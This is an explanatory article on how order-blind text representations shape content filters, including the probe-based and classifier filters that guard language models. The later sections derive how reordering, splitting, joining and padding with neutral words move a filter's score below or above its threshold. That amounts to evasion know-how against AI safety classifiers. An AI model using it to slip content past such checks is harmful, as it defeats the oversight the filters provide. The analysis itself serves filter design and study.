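# Word order in text representations and the evasion of content filters

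## How a text becomes numbers that a filter can score

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words but report different events. A content filter is a program that scores a text and blocks or flags it when the score passes a threshold. Many filters would give these two headlines the same score, because they first turn the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and several common ways of doing this discard word order. A representation is order-blind if it gives the same output for every ordering of the same words, and order-aware if it can give different outputs for different orderings. Order-blindness may matter less in practice than the headlines suggest, since most texts on an unwanted subject also contain the vocabulary of that subject.

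Suppose a newspaper wants a filter to flag incoming headlines that report an animal biting a person, so that an editor can check them. The filter should flag "Dog bites man" but not "Man bites dog."

### From words to one vector

*When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (Li, Allein and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. The pipeline converts each word into numbers, then uses those to produce numbers for the whole sentence. A classifier then turns the sentence's numbers into an answer.

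The simplest representation is the bag of words, a list of numbers that record how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the text. With a vocabulary of "dog", "bites", "man" and "walks", the headlines "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" both become (1, 1, 1, 0). Stanford NLP's *Term frequency and weighting* gives the example of "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which are identical as bags of words.

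TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, uses the same list but reduces the counts of terms that occur in many documents. "The" occurs in nearly every document, so it gets a small weight, while a rarer word such as "lioness" gets a larger one. The weight depends on the word and the collection of documents, not on the word's position in the sentence.

Counts have another weakness, unrelated to word order, which is that they treat all different words as equally unrelated. In a bag of words, "lioness" is as far from "zebra" as it is from "sick". Word vectors fix this. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) starts with a simple version that counts neighbouring words. In Wikipedia, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital"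 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. The vectors used in practice are shorter and denser, with perhaps a few hundred numbers, and the individual numbers have no labels. Word vectors help filters considerably, because a classifier built on counts relies on words that appeared in its training data, whereas one built on word vectors can also score a new word whose vector is similar to that of a familiar one.

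The standard measure of that resemblance is cosine similarity. Multiply the two vectors place by place, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths because the dot product alone favours long vectors, as Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two with no nonzero dimensions in common have a cosine of 0. Based only on the Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", the cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018.

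A sentence has several words, though, and the classifier needs one list of fixed length. The easiest solution is the averaged vector, the mean of the word vectors of the text. For the newspaper filter, let each word have just two numbers:

- dog: (0.9, 0.3)
- bites: (0.3, 0.9)
- man: (0.0, 0.3)

The mean is (0.4, 0.5). "Man bites dog" has the same mean, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In their review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) make the same observation about "dog chased human" and "human chased dog". They also find that averaging is hard to beat on many tasks.

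### From the vector to a decision

A linear score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, plus a constant. Say the newspaper's filter has weights 2 and 3 and a constant of −1.8. "Dog bites man" then scores

2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.5 − 1.8 = 0.5

If "walks" has the vector (0.3, 0.0), "man walks dog" averages to (0.4, 0.2) and scores −0.4. With the threshold at 0, the filter correctly flags the first headline and passes the second. It also flags "man bites dog", which has the same averaged vector as the first and so the same score of 0.5.

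In a real filter, the weights come from training on labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe the most common method, logistic regression, which also passes the score z through the function 1 / (1 + e^−z) to get a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. The scores 0.5 and −0.4 become 0.62 and 0.40. Because this function always increases, a threshold of 0.5 on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on the score. Their worked example classifies a film review by six features, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words, and whether "no" occurs. Shuffling the words of the review would not change any of the six.

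The filter's operator chooses the threshold, and that choice can remove most of the data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes a filter for English text that consists only of a score and a threshold, and reports that 28.2% of the data remained after filtering. The score comes from fastText, a fast classifier that learns vectors for words and short runs of words and computes a linear score from them.

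### Transformers, activations and probes

The newspaper filter gives "dog" the same vector wherever it appears, but a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, changes a word's vector depending on the text around it. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers in these vectors, one vector per token in each layer, are the network's activations. According to Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, each vector in BERT, an early and much-studied transformer, should carry information about all the other tokens from the second layer on, and hence about word order.

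A filter can also score a language model's internal activations directly, using a small classifier called a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which takes the activation of every token at one layer near the middle of the model, multiplies each by the same weights, and averages the results over the text. Averaging is a form of pooling, which combines the vectors or scores of all the tokens into one, for instance by taking their mean or maximum. Apart from the constant, the arithmetic is the same as the newspaper filter's, but the vectors differ. Activations already depend on word order, so averaging does not necessarily make the score blind to it.

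The same researchers also tried a filter with two thresholds. It passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and lets a large language model decide if the score is in between. This filter missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, while using the language model for fewer than one prompt in ten.

### Where cheap filters run

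Filters that need little compute are used at several stages of building and running a language model. They handle the most text in pretraining data, from which a model first learns. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Of the methods they compared, fastText used orders of magnitude less compute than even a small language model, and matching against a list of names used less still. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports a two-step filter for more than 400 million documents, in which a list of about 6,000 terms cleared around 90% of them and a classifier checked the rest, for less than 1% extra computation. For filters in front of a chat model, the concern is cost and delay per request. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard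 Your LLM?*, compared classifiers on TF-IDF features with transformer classifiers at catching jailbreaks (prompts written to get a chat model to produce harmful content). The cheapest transformer they fine-tuned cost 45 times as much per request as a simple TF-IDF classifier. Probes add little computation because they use activations the chat model has already computed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens all of Claude's traffic with a probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, at about 1% additional compute. Filters on outputs have to keep up with the text as it is generated. Anthropic's earlier classifier for replies, described in *Exstill* (2026), scores a reply token by token and stops the generation once the score crosses the threshold.

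### Counting a filter's errors

A false positive is a text that the filter flags and should have passed. A false negative is one that it passes and should have flagged. Suppose the newspaper runs its filter over 1,000 headlines, 100 of which really do report an animal biting a person:

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal bites person (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
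| Anything else (900) | 40 false positives | 860 true negatives |

The false negative rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. An editor could accept these rates, but a chat service could not, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless and refusing one harmless request in 23 would drive users away. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kramár and colleagues also weight false positives on ordinary requests most heavily when they set a threshold.

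F1 combines both kinds of error into one number. Hockenmaier's *CS447 Natural Language Processing* defines precision P as the share of flagged texts that should have been flagged (here 80 of 120, or 0.67), and recall R as the share of texts needing a flag that the filter flagged (80 of 100, or 0.80). It defines F1 as their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), or 0.73 here.

F1 ignores true negatives, so it depends on the share of attacks in the test set. One of the test sets that Majhi and colleagues use is 97% attacks, so a filter that flagged everything in it would have an F1 of about 0.98. A high F1 on one collection of texts also may not carry over to another. The best classifier that Chen and colleagues built scored 0.96 on documents they had generated for the purpose, but when they added it as a second step to a filter for real pretraining data, the filter no longer reduced the trained model's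 harmful knowledge. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones.

F1 is also computed at one particular threshold, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a test set consists entirely of pairs like the two headlines, with one positive and one negative in each pair, any filter that ignores word order gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however good its word vectors. The same filter can come close to 1 on a test set where such pairs are rare. An AUROC measured on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of whether a filter uses word order.

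### Three operations and two questions

Reordering means changing the order of the words, such as from "dog bites man" to "man bites dog". Splitting means dividing a text into pieces that the filter scores separately, such as "dog bites" and "man". Joining means combining pieces into one text with one score. All three can happen without anyone trying to evade the filter. For example, a system that scores each chat message separately splits the conversation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) identifies examining outputs in isolation as a source of vulnerabilities in earlier filters.

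Order-awareness and interaction are easy to confuse, but distinguishing them helps predict what these operations do to a score. A representation is order-aware if it changes when the order of the words changes. Two parts of a text interact if their combined effect on the score is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, the score may react to the two parts together when it reacts to neither alone.

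A filter can have either property without the other. Suppose a calendar program should warn its owner about any entry that mentions both a picnic and a thunderstorm. A rule that adds one point only when both words occur has an interaction but is order-blind. A score that adds a point for "dog" in first place and subtracts a point for "dog" in last place separates the two headlines, so it is order-aware, but it has no interaction because each word in its place contributes a fixed amount. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that needs both properties, a rule that classifies a review as positive if it contains "love" with no "don't" before it.

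A linear score on word counts has neither property. If "picnic" and "thunderstorm" each add nothing to the score, the two together add nothing. The filter's decision can still depend on a combination of words. Two words that add 0.4 each will together pass a threshold of 0.5 that neither passes alone, so the filter flags only the combination. This happens without any interaction in the score, and only because each word already raised the score separately.

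## What averaging word vectors keeps and loses

The newspaper filter could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and it would have failed with any other word vectors too, because every ordering of a text has the same average. The average does keep most of the information about which words a text contains. A classifier given the average can even predict which of two words came first with better than chance accuracy, but this does not help it tell a sentence from its reversed version.

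### No ordering changes the average

Let a text have L words with the vectors v₁, v₂, …, v_L. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, write its averaged vector as

z = (1/L) (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_L)

Now reorder the words, so that position i holds the word that used to stand at position π(i). The proof is:

1. The new average is (1/L) (v_π(1) + v_π(2) + … + v_π(L)), and since π takes each value from 1 to L exactly once, this sum has the same terms as the old one.
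2. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the new average equals z.

For example, the word vectors might be dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1) and bites = (0.5, 0.8). "Dog bites man" adds up to (1 + 0.5 + 0, 0 + 0.8 + 1) = (1.5, 1.8), and dividing by 3 gives an average of (0.5, 0.6). "Man bites dog" adds up to (0 + 0.5 + 1, 1 + 0.8 + 0), which is also (1.5, 1.8). The other four orderings, such as "bites dog man", have the same average. A text of ten different words has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, nearly all of them gibberish, and they all share one average vector.

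The proof assumes only that a word has the same vector wherever it appears. This is true of classic word vectors but not of transformer activations.

Taking the maximum in each place instead of the mean also loses word order. Both headlines give (1, 1), because the largest number in a list does not depend on the list's order.

### Weights and classifiers cannot bring the order back

A plain average counts "the" as heavily as "lioness", and several schemes correct this with weights. In smooth inverse frequency, or SIF, Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, multiply the vector of each word w by

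a / (a + p(w))

where p(w) is the word's share of all the words in a large collection of text and a is a small constant. With a = 0.0003, the value that Li and colleagues used when they tested the method, a word that makes up 5% of running text gets a weight of about 0.006. A word that occurs once in 100,000 gets 0.97.

Each weight depends only on the word, so weighting only rescales each word's vector, and the proof still applies. If the weights are 0.7 for "dog", 1 for "bites" and 0.4 for "man", the averages for both headlines change from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4) and remain identical. The same is true of TF-IDF weights, which also depend on how often the word occurs in the text, because reordering does not change that count.

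SIF then finds the direction that the vectors of many sentences have in common, and subtracts from each sentence's vector the part that lies along it. This step takes only the weighted average as input, so it cannot distinguish two orderings that have the same weighted average. *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (2019) points out that the original comparison applied the subtraction to SIF but not to the plain average, so it did not isolate the effect of the weights. When both had the subtraction, SIF's lead on similarity tests shrank but did not vanish. On other tasks, SIF can do worse than a plain average. In tests by Li and colleagues, a classifier for film reviews had an error rate of 0.44 with SIF and 0.23 with a plain average of the same word vectors.

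A weighted average can distinguish the two headlines only if a word's weight depends on its position. If the first word counts double, "dog bites man" becomes (0.625, 0.45) and "man bites dog" becomes (0.375, 0.7).

No classifier can work out the word order from the average, however powerful it is. A classifier is a function f applied to the average z, so two texts with the same z get the same output f(z), whether f is a weighted sum or a neural network with a hundred layers. More training data does not change this, and neither does retraining the word vectors along with the classifier, because each word still has a single vector. On a test made of sentences and their reversals, with opposite correct answers, such a classifier gets exactly one of each pair right, for an accuracy of 50%.

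### What a classifier can read from an average

The average preserves fairly well which words a sentence contains. With two numbers per word, many combinations of words could have produced (0.5, 0.6). But word vectors in real use have hundreds of numbers, and a sentence uses perhaps 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so two different short lists of words seldom have nearly the same average. The average keeps the proportions of words but not their counts, so a sentence written twice has the same average as the sentence written once.

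Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, measured how much survives in practice. Their method was to train a small neural network to predict some simple property of a sentence from the sentence's vector alone. If the network succeeds on new sentences, the vector must carry information about the property. They used 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and three tasks:

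- **Length.** Given the sentence vector, choose the number of words from eight ranges, the shortest being 5–8 words and the longest 34–70. Always choosing the commonest range gives an accuracy of 20%.
- **Word content.** Given the sentence vector and the vector of one word, decide whether the word occurs in the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Word order.** Given the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, decide which came first. Guessing again gives 50%.

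They compared averaged word vectors of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 numbers, with vectors from an LSTM, an order-aware network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running vector after each word. They trained the LSTM as an autoencoder, meaning that a second network had to rebuild the sentence from the final vector. They also tested skip-thought vectors, which come from a similar network trained to predict the neighbouring sentences.

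| Task | Guessing | Averaged vector | LSTM autoencoder | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20% | 45–65% | 82–87% | 82% |
| Word order | 50% | 70% | up to 91% | 81% |

Averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin on the word content task. This makes averaging, which takes very little compute, promising for a filter that mainly has to detect which words are present. However, the averages did worse on this task with more dimensions, and every model did worse on longer sentences.

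Adi and colleagues were surprised that the network could infer a sentence's length from the averaged vector, because dividing by L ought to remove the length. They first checked whether this was because certain words tend to occur in long sentences. Replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary barely lowered the accuracy, so that was not the main reason. The better explanation is that the averaged vector gets shorter as the sentence gets longer. The numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so they cancel more as more vectors are averaged. For unrelated vectors of length 1, the average of 4 has a typical length of about 0.5, and the average of 16 about 0.25. The network can therefore infer the sentence's length from the vector's length.

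### Why the order can be guessed

The network scored 70% on word order, 20 points better than guessing. This seems to contradict the proof that an average holds no information about the order.

Adi and colleagues found out why by removing the sentence vector, so that the network had to predict which of two words came first from the words alone. Its accuracy fell by only about 3 points. Nearly all of its success came from the general tendency of some words to precede others in the language. The remaining 3 points may come from the other words in the sentence, which can change the odds for a particular pair.

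They then randomly shuffled the words in every sentence and repeated the test. For averaged vectors, accuracy on word order dropped to chance, while accuracy on length and word content stayed the same. The LSTM, trained only on normal sentences, did about as well on shuffled sentences as on normal ones, so its vectors do record word order.

Someone who sees only the averaged vector can best guess the order of words A and B by always choosing the more common one. If A comes before B in a share q of all texts made of one particular set of words, this guess is right in a share max(q, 1 − q) of them. Suppose a newspaper's archive has 95 headlines that read "dog bites man" for every 5 that read "man bites dog". Always guessing that "dog" comes first is right 95% of the time, but wrong for every "man bites dog". If the two headlines were equally common, the guess would be no better than chance.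 A sentence and its reversal have the same averaged vector and so get the same guess, which makes accuracy on such pairs 50%, however high it is on ordinary text.

People are also good at this kind of guessing. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses* (2022), Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues reduced clauses from real English text to a verb and two nouns, without grammatical endings. Participants saw the verb followed by the nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog", and chose the noun that named the one doing the action. They were right 88 to 90% of the time across four experiments, and Russian speakers were right 87% of the time with Russian clauses.

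A neural network did about as well from word vectors, scoring 82 to 91% on three collections of English text and a median of 87% across 30 languages. Mahowald and colleagues gave it the three vectors side by side, with the verb first and the nouns in random order. This input was easier to use than an average because the network could still tell the words apart.

Participants made the fewest mistakes on clauses with a living subject and a lifeless object, like "guys cooked food". They made more when both were living, since "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch", and the most when the subject was lifeless and the object living, as in "shops have owners". On about 5% of the clauses, more than half of the participants chose the wrong noun. These clauses run against expectation, so a guess based on what is usual is wrong more often than a random one.

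Pronouns make the problem smaller in English. "She helped him" becomes "he helped her" when the roles change, so the two sentences contain different words and normally have different averages. Mahowald and colleagues had excluded clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of their original sample. With those included, they estimate that the words alone would be enough to tell who did what in about 95% of English clauses of this type. The estimate covers only subject, verb and object. It would be harder to work out all the relations in a long sentence with several clauses from a shuffled list of its words.

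### Why averages did well for years

Before transformers became dominant, researchers repeatedly compared averages with networks that process words in order, and the averages were often competitive. *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (Hill, Cho and Korhonen, 2016) reports one of the broadest comparisons. All the models learned without labels made for the purpose, mostly from 70 million sentences from books. They included models that ignore word order, such as averages, sums of word vectors and TF-IDF counts, and models that use it, such as skip-thought vectors, autoencoders and the inner vectors of translation systems.

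In the supervised tests, they trained a logistic regression on the resulting vectors for six tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews and sorting questions by type. The order-aware models averaged 76.3 on these tasks and the order-blind ones 76.6. In the unsupervised tests, they computed the cosine between the vectors of two sentences and correlated it with human ratings of how related the sentences were. The average correlation was 0.55 for the order-blind models and 0.42 for the order-aware ones.

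The gap in the unsupervised tests is weaker evidence about word order than it looks. Hill and colleagues note that the order-aware networks learned their vectors together with a non-linear decoder, so the vectors may hold useful information that cosine similarity does not detect. A trained classifier is more likely to extract it, and in the tests that use one, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points.

Both sets of averages also mix models with different training data. The same study offers a cleaner comparison between an order-blind version and a recurrent, order-aware version of a model trained to match dictionary definitions to the words they define. When both started from ready-made word vectors, the order-blind version scored higher on all six supervised tasks, for example 76.7 to 72.5 on film reviews. The largest success of an order-aware model was on sorting questions, where skip-thought vectors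 reached 92.2 and TF-IDF counts 85.0. Word order may explain little of that gap. Hill and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next sentence has an advantage with questions because the next sentence is often the answer.

Two years later, Shen and colleagues compared simple pooling of word vectors with LSTMs and with convolutional networks, which compute features from short runs of neighbouring words. Pooling did as well or better on most of the 17 datasets they used. In sorting Yahoo questions by topic, a plain average was 73.1% accurate, an LSTM 70.8% and a 29-layer convolutional network 73.4%. A pooling model that combined the mean and the maximum had 61,000 parameters besides the word vectors and trained in 63 seconds, while the LSTM had 1.8 million and took 598 seconds.

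They then tested how much an order-aware model gains from word order. They shuffled the words of every sentence in the training set, trained an LSTM on the result, and tested it on normal text. The shuffling prevented the LSTM from learning anything from word order.

| Dataset | Task | Trained on normal text | Trained on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Topic of a question | 72.78% | 72.89% |
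| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 78.02% | 77.68% |
| Yelp polarity | Whether a review is positive | 95.11% | 93.49% |

Shuffling made no difference for topics. For reviews, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which meant a third more errors (6.5%, up from 4.9%). The shuffled LSTM then scored almost the same as the plain average, which reached 93.59% on the same data, so the ability to use word order probably accounts for most of the LSTM's lead.

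The LSTM misclassified one negative review only after training on shuffled words. The reviewer calls the staff friendly, the selection nice and the food "not great", and wonders why everyone likes the place. The review contains many positive words, so it looks like praise when word order is ignored.

Text length matters as well. On single sentences from film reviews, the plain average scored 77.6% and a convolutional network 81.5%, a wider gap than on the much longer Yelp reviews. Shen and colleagues think word order matters more in short texts because their words provide less evidence.

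### Rare sentences or undemanding tests

Hill and colleagues called the role of word order unclear and offered two explanations for their result. Sentences whose meaning depends on word order, and cannot be worked out from the meanings of the words alone, may be rare. Or the available tests may not measure the parts of meaning that depend on order. They saw some support for the second explanation in the good scores of TF-IDF, which has no information about meaning beyond word frequency.

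The experiments with shuffled clauses are the best evidence that sentences that depend on word order are rare. If people can tell who did what from the words alone in nearly nine clauses out of ten, a model that ignores order should lose little accuracy on an ordinary test, a connection Mahowald and colleagues also draw. The model's average score may fall by only a few points even if it fails on the sentences where order is essential.

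There is also good evidence that the tests were undemanding, because order-blind models do badly when a test is about order. Li and colleagues compared averages and their variants with order-aware models on sentences containing connectives like "because" or "but". In one task, half of the sentences had their two clauses swapped, as in "I am sick because I go to the doctor", and a classifier had to detect the swap. Its error rate was 0.46 to 0.50 with the order-blind vectors and 0.29 to 0.41 with the order-aware ones. Guessing gives 0.50.

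On PAWS, a paraphrase test in which word order often decides the answer, the order-blind vectors had error rates of 0.43 to 0.44. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would give about the same error rate, since 56% of the pairs in the test set are not paraphrases. The best order-aware model had an error rate of 0.26, but two versions of BERT, which are also order-aware, had error rates of 0.42. On film reviews the difference largely disappeared, with error rates of 0.22 to 0.23 for plain averages and 0.16 to 0.26 for the order-aware models.

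The two explanations are compatible. Most test sets are samples of ordinary text, and if word order seldom decides the meaning of ordinary text, it will seldom decide the answer in the test. That is a good reason to use an average for sorting news by topic. It is a weaker reason for a content filter, because the people who write the texts may benefit from the filter's mistakes. If they do, the share of difficult sentences in Wikipedia or restaurant reviews is a poor guide to their share in the filter's traffic.

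According to *StaRSE* (2026), a paper on compact sentence vectors for Russian, the strongest sentence representations now come from models that compute each word's vector in context. Averages remain in use because they need only a table lookup and a mean. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) improve the table by extracting word vectors from a transformer and refining them for use in sentences. On some datasets, averages of these vectors rival SimCSE, a basic transformer model for sentences. Although the transformer takes word order into account, the finished table has only one vector per word, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" still get the same average.

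## What reordering, splitting and joining do to an order-blind score

A linear score on an averaged vector is about the simplest filter anyone can build from word vectors. A few lines of algebra are enough to work out how the score changes when someone reorders a text, splits it or joins it to another. The results below come from the formulas alone, not from measurements of any deployed filter.

### One score for each word

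Take a linear score with weights w and constant c, applied to the average z of n word vectors:

S = w · z + c

Multiplying the average by w gives the same result as multiplying each word vector by w and then averaging. The constant can go inside the average too, since the mean of n copies of c is c:

S = (1/n) [(w · v₁ + c) + (w · v₂ + c) + … + (w · vₙ + c)]

Each word therefore has a fixed score, s = w · v + c, and the score of the text is the mean of its words' scores. With the newspaper filter's weights of 2 and 3 and constant of −1.8, "dog" scores 0.9, "bites" 1.5 and "man" −0.9. Their mean is 0.5, the score the filter gave the whole headline.

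Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, prove this for fastText when its features are single words, not runs of words. They also show that with m classes, a word's vector never needs more than m − 1 numbers. A filter that only flags or passes has two classes, so one number per word is enough. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016), which introduced fastText, used ten numbers per word even to classify reviews as positive or negative. Longer pretrained vectors are still useful for scoring words that don't appear in the labelled examples.

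The rest of this section uses rounder numbers. "Dog" scores 0.2, "bites" 0.9, "man" 0.1 and every other word 0, unless an example gives it another score. The filter flags a text if its mean word score is above 0.35.

### Reordering

"Dog bites man" scores (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4, so the filter flags it. "Man bites dog" also scores 0.4. Reordering the words of a flagged text cannot lower its score, so it cannot get the text past this filter. Reordering might lower the score under an order-aware filter.

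The filter gets one of the two headlines wrong at every threshold. A threshold below 0.4 produces a false positive, and one of 0.4 or more produces a false negative.

Reordering an English sentence often adds words. "The man was bitten by the dog" reports the same event as "dog bites man" but has seven words. Even if "bitten" also scores 0.9, the mean is 1.2 / 7 = 0.17 and the filter passes the sentence. The drop comes entirely from the four added words "the", "was", "by" and "the". Comparing the scores of rephrased sentences therefore measures the effect of word order only if the words stay the same.

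### Splitting

Suppose we cut a text of n words into k pieces, where piece i has nᵢ words and score Sᵢ.

1. S₁ is the mean of n₁ word scores, so those word scores add up to n₁S₁. The same holds for every other piece.
2. Every word belongs to exactly one piece, so the word scores of the whole text add up to n₁S₁ + n₂S₂ + … + n_kS_k.
3. Dividing by n gives the score of the whole:

S = (n₁/n) S₁ + (n₂/n) S₂ + … + (n_k/n) S_k

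A text's score is the mean of its pieces' scores, weighted by length. "Dog bites" scores 0.55 and "man" scores 0.1, so "dog bites man" scores (2/3) × 0.55 + (1/3) × 0.1 = 0.4.

The whole text's score is a weighted mean of its pieces' scores, so at least one piece scores at least as high as the whole. If the filter flags the whole, it also flags at least one piece, wherever the text is cut. Cutting after "dog" instead gives 0.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "bites man", so one piece is again above the threshold.

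The other pieces may pass, as "man" does here. The rest of the text then gets through if the system drops only the flagged piece, but not if it blocks the whole exchange.

The formula has to include the lengths of the pieces. The unweighted mean of 0.55 and 0.1 is 0.325, which is below the threshold, although the score of the whole headline is above it. A system that averages the scores of the pieces without weighting them by length can therefore pass a text that it would have flagged if it had scored the text as a whole.

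Cutting a piece further never lowers the highest score. Scoring pieces therefore flags every text that scoring the whole would flag, plus others, some of which are false positives. "Man bites into sandwich at charity lunch" scores 1.0 / 7 = 0.14 as a whole, but its first two words alone score 0.5. If the pieces are single words, the filter flags every text that contains "bites", so it works as a list of forbidden words.

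The argument relies on a few assumptions:

- **The cuts fall between words.** A cut inside a word creates two fragments, which may have quite different scores from the original word.
- **The features are the same for the whole and the pieces.** If the filter also scores pairs of neighbouring words, a cut removes the pair on either side of it. If the vectors come from a transformer, a word's vector can change when its context disappears.
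- **Every occurrence of a word counts.** Suppose a filter averages over distinct words only, and two pieces share a word that scores 0 and each have one other word that scores 0.9. Each piece scores 0.45, but the whole has three distinct words and scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would flag the whole and neither piece.
- **The threshold is the same for every piece.** An operator who raises it for short texts, to avoid false positives, gives up the guarantee.

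### Joining and padding

Under the same formula, a joined text never scores above its highest-scoring piece, so if every piece passes, the joined text passes too. The filter therefore cannot detect harm that arises only from the combination. For example, the calendar program should warn about an entry with both a picnic and a thunderstorm, but a filter that averages word scores can flag "picnic thunderstorm" only if it also flags "picnic" or "thunderstorm" alone.

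The filter's strength against splitting and its weakness against joining are logically the same property. "If the filter flags the whole, it flags some piece" means the same as "if the filter passes every piece, it passes the whole." So no filter that judges one text at a time can have the strength without the weakness, whatever kind of score it uses. A filter that catches a combination of individually acceptable pieces will pass those pieces when they arrive separately.

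Joining can also lower a score. If a text of n words scores S, adding m words with a mean score of t gives

(nS + mt) / (n + m)

"Dog bites man today" scores 1.2 / 4 = 0.3, and the filter passes it. Writers who aren't trying to evade the filter often dilute their scores in the same way. A 600-word article about a village fair would score close to zero even if it contained the sentence "Dog bites man." Scoring each sentence separately recovers that sentence's high score but also produces more false positives.

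Whether a word is neutral depends on the threshold T. If s is a word's score, the mean score is above T exactly when the differences s − T add up to more than 0. With T = 0.35, "dog" contributes −0.15, "bites" +0.55 and "man" −0.25, for a total of +0.15. Adding "today" contributes −0.35 and makes the total negative. A word that scored exactly 0.35 would never change the decision, however often someone added it.

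Zolotov and Kung use a similar fact in one of their proofs. Their version of fastText has no constant and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, this amounts to a threshold of 0 on the difference between the two scores. They show that adding any number of copies of a text whose word vectors sum to zero leaves the chosen class unchanged. However, the probability assigned to that class moves towards one half, so padding can still bring a text below the threshold of an operator who flags only texts with a probability above 0.9.

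### Sums, maxima and cosines

Other ways of combining the same word scores respond differently to splitting and padding, although all of them remain order-blind.

| Score | "Dog bites man" | "Dog bites" | "Man" | "Dog bites man" with three words that score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Sum divided by √n | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
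| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With a sum and a threshold of 1.15, the filter flags the whole headline, which scores 1.2, but neither of its pieces, which score 1.1 and 0.1. Splitting a text now helps it get through, and joining pieces that passed separately can get them flagged. Words that score 0 no longer lower the total, but small scores add up, so twelve harmless words that score 0.1 each also reach 1.2. The mean avoids this because, for a text of n words, a mean above T is the same as a sum above nT, a threshold that rises with the length of the text.

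*Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which describes two models for turning sentences into vectors, contains a compromise between the sum and the mean. This compromise divides the sum by the square root of the sentence's length, so that length does not dominate the differences between short sentences. Joining two pieces of equal length and equal positive score then multiplies the score by √2, or about 1.41, whereas the sum would double and the mean would stay the same.

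Splitting, joining and neutral padding don't affect the maximum of the word scores, because the highest-scoring word in a text is also the highest-scoring word in one of its pieces. But a single word then determines the score, so "man bites sandwich" scores as high as "dog bites man".

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) ranks sum, mean and maximum by how much they preserve of a collection of vectors. It studies networks that compute a vector for each node of a graph from the vectors of its neighbours, which are unordered, like the words in a bag of words. With suitable vectors, a sum preserves the whole collection, including how often each element occurs. A mean preserves only the proportions of the elements, and a maximum preserves only which elements occur.

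Cosine similarity behaves differently from all of these. Suppose a filter measures the cosine between a text's vector and the direction (1, 1). Two pieces with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Their sum is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 1.0. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter passes both pieces but flags the combination. The result is the same whether the filter adds or averages the word vectors, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length.

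The reason is in the denominator. For two pieces with vectors a and b and a filter direction u,

cos(a + b, u) = (|a| cos(a, u) + |b| cos(b, u)) / |a + b|

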